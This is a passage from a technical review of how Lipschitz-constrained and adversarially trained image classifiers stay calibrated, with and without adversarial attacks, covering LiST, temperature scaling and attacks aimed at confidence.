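| $L = 4$ | 78.2% | 13.46% | −13.45 | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| $L = 16$ | 85.5% | 3.21% | −3.18 | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| $L = 32$ | 86.7% | 1.60% | +1.48 | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| $L = 128$ | 88.6% | 5.51% | +5.51 | 32.8% | 0.8% |
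| LiST | 86.6% | 0.79% | −0.15 | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset of 3 | 76.9% | 1.17% | +0.11 | 53.0% | 63.1% |

The signed error changes steadily from underconfidence to overconfidence as the limit loosens. This is the clearest evidence here that a network's smoothness affects its calibration. But more robustness does not necessarily mean better calibration, since the network with $L = 4$ was more robust than the one with $L = 32$ but much worse calibrated.

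The training loss subtracts the offset in the last row from the correct class's logit, so the network has to separate the classes by a larger gap. Raising the offset from 0 to 3 lowered accuracy by almost 10 points and raised accuracy under attack by 10 points, while the ECE stayed close to 1 per cent. A user can therefore choose how much accuracy to trade for robustness without losing calibration.

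Temperature scaling a fixed-limit network might achieve nearly the same result as LiST with less effort. The fixed-limit network with $L = 4$ has almost the same accuracy and robustness as LiST with an offset of 3, and differs mainly in its ECE. Its confidences are almost all too low, which a single temperature can often correct, and its certified radii would not change. Chiron and colleagues compared all methods without temperature scaling to measure calibration straight from training. But LiST fits a temperature on held-out data after every epoch, so it uses information that the other methods didn't have.

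The exact value of 0.79 per cent also deserves little weight. On 10,000 test pictures, a perfectly calibrated network with similar confidences would by chance have an ECE of roughly 0.8 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper reports an ECE of 1.27 per cent for what appears to be the same setting, and a certified accuracy of 25.8 per cent instead of 34.5.

LiST also had low calibration error on other datasets. Its ECE was 1.6 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet, although accuracy was only 57 and 43 per cent. With just 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, it reached a limit of 5.2 and an ECE of 2.2 per cent. The main drawback is training time, as the search for the limit took about 2,200 epochs on CIFAR-10, compared with 100 for the ordinary network. At about the same accuracy, LiST was also less robust to attacks than adversarial training (43 against 62 per cent), but it provides guarantees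 that adversarial training does not.

### Calibration while inputs are under attack

The preceding tables give ECEs only for unattacked pictures. Robust networks have a clearer advantage in keeping their confidence meaningful during an attack. Grabinski and colleagues found that ordinary networks under a PGD attack were often more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones. For one Wide ResNet, the AUROC for separating right from wrong answers by confidence was 0.93 on clean pictures but 0.28, worse than chance, under PGD. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture scored 0.88 on clean pictures and 0.96 under PGD.

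The advantage was smaller for an attack that queries the network without using its gradients. Grabinski and colleagues suspect that robust networks have partly overfitted to the gradient-based attacks used in their training. ECE is also a poor measure under strong attacks, because if a network gets every attacked picture wrong, its ECE equals its mean confidence.

Other attacks change a network's confidence without changing the predicted class. They can lower confidence in correct answers, which could overload the people who review uncertain cases, or raise confidence in wrong ones. Accuracy stays the same, so a test of accuracy alone wouldn't detect them. Ledda and colleagues treat all such attacks as shifts within the range of uncertainty that an attacker can produce for a given image. They tested 23 adversarially trained networks, 15 on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet, and conclude that adversarial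 training also protects confidence, without a special defence.

Ledda and colleagues' argument is convincing for attacks that lower confidence. With two classes, uncertainty is greatest at the decision boundary, so an attacker who can't reach the boundary can't make the network maximally uncertain. The argument is weaker for attacks that raise confidence. They reason that a robust network starts from higher uncertainty, so the attacker has further to go. But a prediction with a confidence of 0.8 also leaves more room for an increase than one with 0.99. The limit on the attacker is how quickly the confidence can change, which depends on the network's smoothness.

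Their two-class model also shows how much calibration can differ between clean and attacked inputs. With a true probability of 0.9 and an attack strength of 0.1, the network predicts A with a confidence of 0.82, and its ECE on clean inputs is 0.08. An attacker who knows the labels lowers the confidence to 0.72 whenever A is correct and raises it to 0.92 whenever A is wrong. The network still predicts A every time and is right 90 per cent of the time, but every prediction at 0.72 is now right and every prediction at 0.92 is wrong, so the ECE rises to 0.34. Temperature scaling can't fix this, because it can't reverse the order of the two confidences.

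Training on attacks of this kind is one possible defence. Chiron and colleagues compared such a method, calibration attack adversarial training, with others. On clean CIFAR-10 images it gave an ECE of 8.30 per cent, slightly worse than the 7.67 per cent for PGD training, and it was also somewhat less robust to attacks on the predicted class. *Soften to Defend* softens the training labels instead, which lowered the ECE of an adversarially trained network both under PGD and under an attack that only queries the network.
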